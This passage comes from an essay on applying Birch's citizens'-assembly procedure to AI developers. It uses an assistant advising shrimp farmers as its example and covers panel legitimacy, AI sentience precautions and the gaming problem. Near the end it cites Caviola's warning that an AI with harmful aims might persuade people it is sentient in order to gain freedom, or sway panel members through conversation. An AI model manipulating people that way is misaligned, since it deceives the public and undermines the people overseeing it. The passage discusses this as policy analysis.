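To judge reasonable necessity, the experts would compare the burden of each option. Welfare advice takes the farmer a minute to read. A limit or a refusal would burden him more, especially if he runs a small farm and the assistant is the only consultant he can afford. Large companies would hire someone instead and continue as before. If the panel found welfare advice adequate, the two stricter options would fail this test. Members who thought the remaining risk too high would have to explain to the small farmer why he should bear a burden that his larger competitors could avoid.

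The hardest problem is consistency. Farmers also ask about chickens, and the evidence that chickens can suffer is much stronger. If the assistant warned shrimp farmers but helped chicken farmers fill their sheds without comment, the panel would have to justify the difference or extend its rule to chickens. Extending the rule would bring in mainstream meat production, where people agree much less about what is proportionate. The panel should also ask whether lower shrimp densities would lead companies to dig more ponds, perhaps by clearing mangrove forest.

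On these guesses, the answer with welfare advice does best. It would also cost the developer least, since it loses no customers. If the developer had written the list and chosen the experts, outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel had picked the best rule or the most convenient one for the developer.

The developer would then have to turn the verdict into instructions that a model can follow. To test them, it could write several hundred versions of the farmer's question, in different languages, and count how often the assistant includes accurate welfare advice. It would need separate tests for agents, because a rule about answers wouldn't affect an agent that orders the extra young shrimps and adjusts the feeders without giving any advice.

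### What does not carry over from the state

A British panel advises the British government on rules for people in Britain. An AI company has users in many countries, and it isn't obvious which public its panel should resemble. Collective Constitutional AI sampled Americans, but most shrimp farms are in Asia and Latin America. Ovadya and colleagues argue that panels chosen by lot can work globally. If a panel of 150 matched the world's population, about 27 members would come from India, 26 from China, 6 from the United States and 1 from Britain. This panel would disagree more about animals than a national one would, and no member could claim to represent an electorate. A company could instead hold a panel in each large country and let the rules vary, as laws do. But a farmer might then get around a strict rule by telling the assistant that he was in another country.

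The company also chooses the question. A company that sells software to farms might ask how its assistant can support "responsible growth" in shrimp farming, and a panel answering that question is unlikely to recommend that the assistant refuse to help. Under L4, a company would have to hold a panel whenever certain conditions were met, so it couldn't avoid an awkward subject by never raising it, but it would still define those conditions. An independent body could set both the questions and the conditions, provided the company could neither dismiss it nor cut its budget.

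A deeper problem is that a company has no parliament. Birch lets politicians make the final decision because voters can remove them, but a company's directors mainly answer to shareholders. If the panel only advises, the company can drop any recommendation that costs money. If the panel's rules are binding, 150 people whom nobody can remove are making rules for millions. Users can switch to a competitor, but that mostly protects users who want fewer rules, not the shrimps.

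L2 might be the best compromise for a private panel. The panel's rule would take effect by default, and the company could reject it only on grounds it had published beforehand, such as illegality or technical failure. Even then, the panel would have authority only over a company that had agreed to the arrangement. A rule that every developer had to follow would require a government to convene the panel and a parliament to pass the law. That would restore much of Birch's original procedure, at least within one country.

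Finally, AI systems change much faster than the ways kitchens handle crabs. A developer might release several models between the invitations to a panel and its report. This matters less if members decide how an assistant should behave and leave the technical methods to engineers, since people's views about crowding shrimps don't change with every release. The developer could test each new model against the same rule, but would need a new panel when systems gained abilities that the first panel hadn't considered, such as running a farm without a farmer.

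### Precautions for AI systems themselves

When Birch wrote his book, he thought no AI system was yet a sentience candidate, but he counted large language models as investigation priorities. Under his run-ahead principle, regulation of sentient AI should always be stricter than current technology alone would justify, to allow for where the technology might credibly go. He fears that a breakthrough could produce the first sentience candidate before society has discussed what to do about it.

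He wants citizens' assemblies to apply the PARC tests to proposals such as these:

- The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would ban, until 2050, all research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so.
- Birch would require a licence for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. They would have to follow a code of practice that includes rules on transparency.

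An assembly might find that the ban is excessive, or that licensing leaves too much risk. It would also struggle to decide which research either measure should cover. A ban on copying animal nervous systems would not cover chatbots, but a ban broad enough to include them would stop most of the industry. Birch leans towards licensing but offers it only as a proposal. He suspects that a country may eventually need a referendum on welfare protection for AI because the social consequences would be large.

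The hybrid procedure depends on experts, and their task is harder with AI than with animals. A crab tends its wound without knowing that scientists treat this as a sign of pain, but a language model has learned from so much human writing about feelings that it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. He concludes that experts should ignore what such models say about themselves and look inside them for mechanisms that are important in theories of consciousness. Researchers didn't yet know how to do this reliably.

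*When Should We Protect AI?* ties duties directly to levels of evidence. For example, moderate evidence that a system is conscious would trigger an ethical review, and stronger evidence of a lasting identity would bring protection against erasing its memory. A company could apply such a scheme quickly, but choosing the duties requires a judgement about proportionality, so on Birch's view a panel should choose them.

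Governments have done little to prepare for the possibility of sentient AI. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, scored 31 jurisdictions on their readiness and rated none higher than "partially prepared". Britain scored highest, with 49 out of 100, partly because of its 2022 Act on animal sentience. Rost used a language model to help produce the scores, so they are only a rough guide.

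Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, warns that the public and experts may come to disagree about which systems are sentient. People might grow attached to a chatbot that feels nothing, or dismiss a suffering system that doesn't seem human. According to a survey that Rost cites, one in five American adults already believes that some AI systems are sentient, so about 30 members of a representative American panel of 150 would start with that belief. Caviola adds that an AI system with harmful aims could persuade people that it was sentient in order to gain more freedom. Unlike a crab, an AI system could also influence panel members through conversation, since members of an assembly on AI might well consult a chatbot at home each evening.
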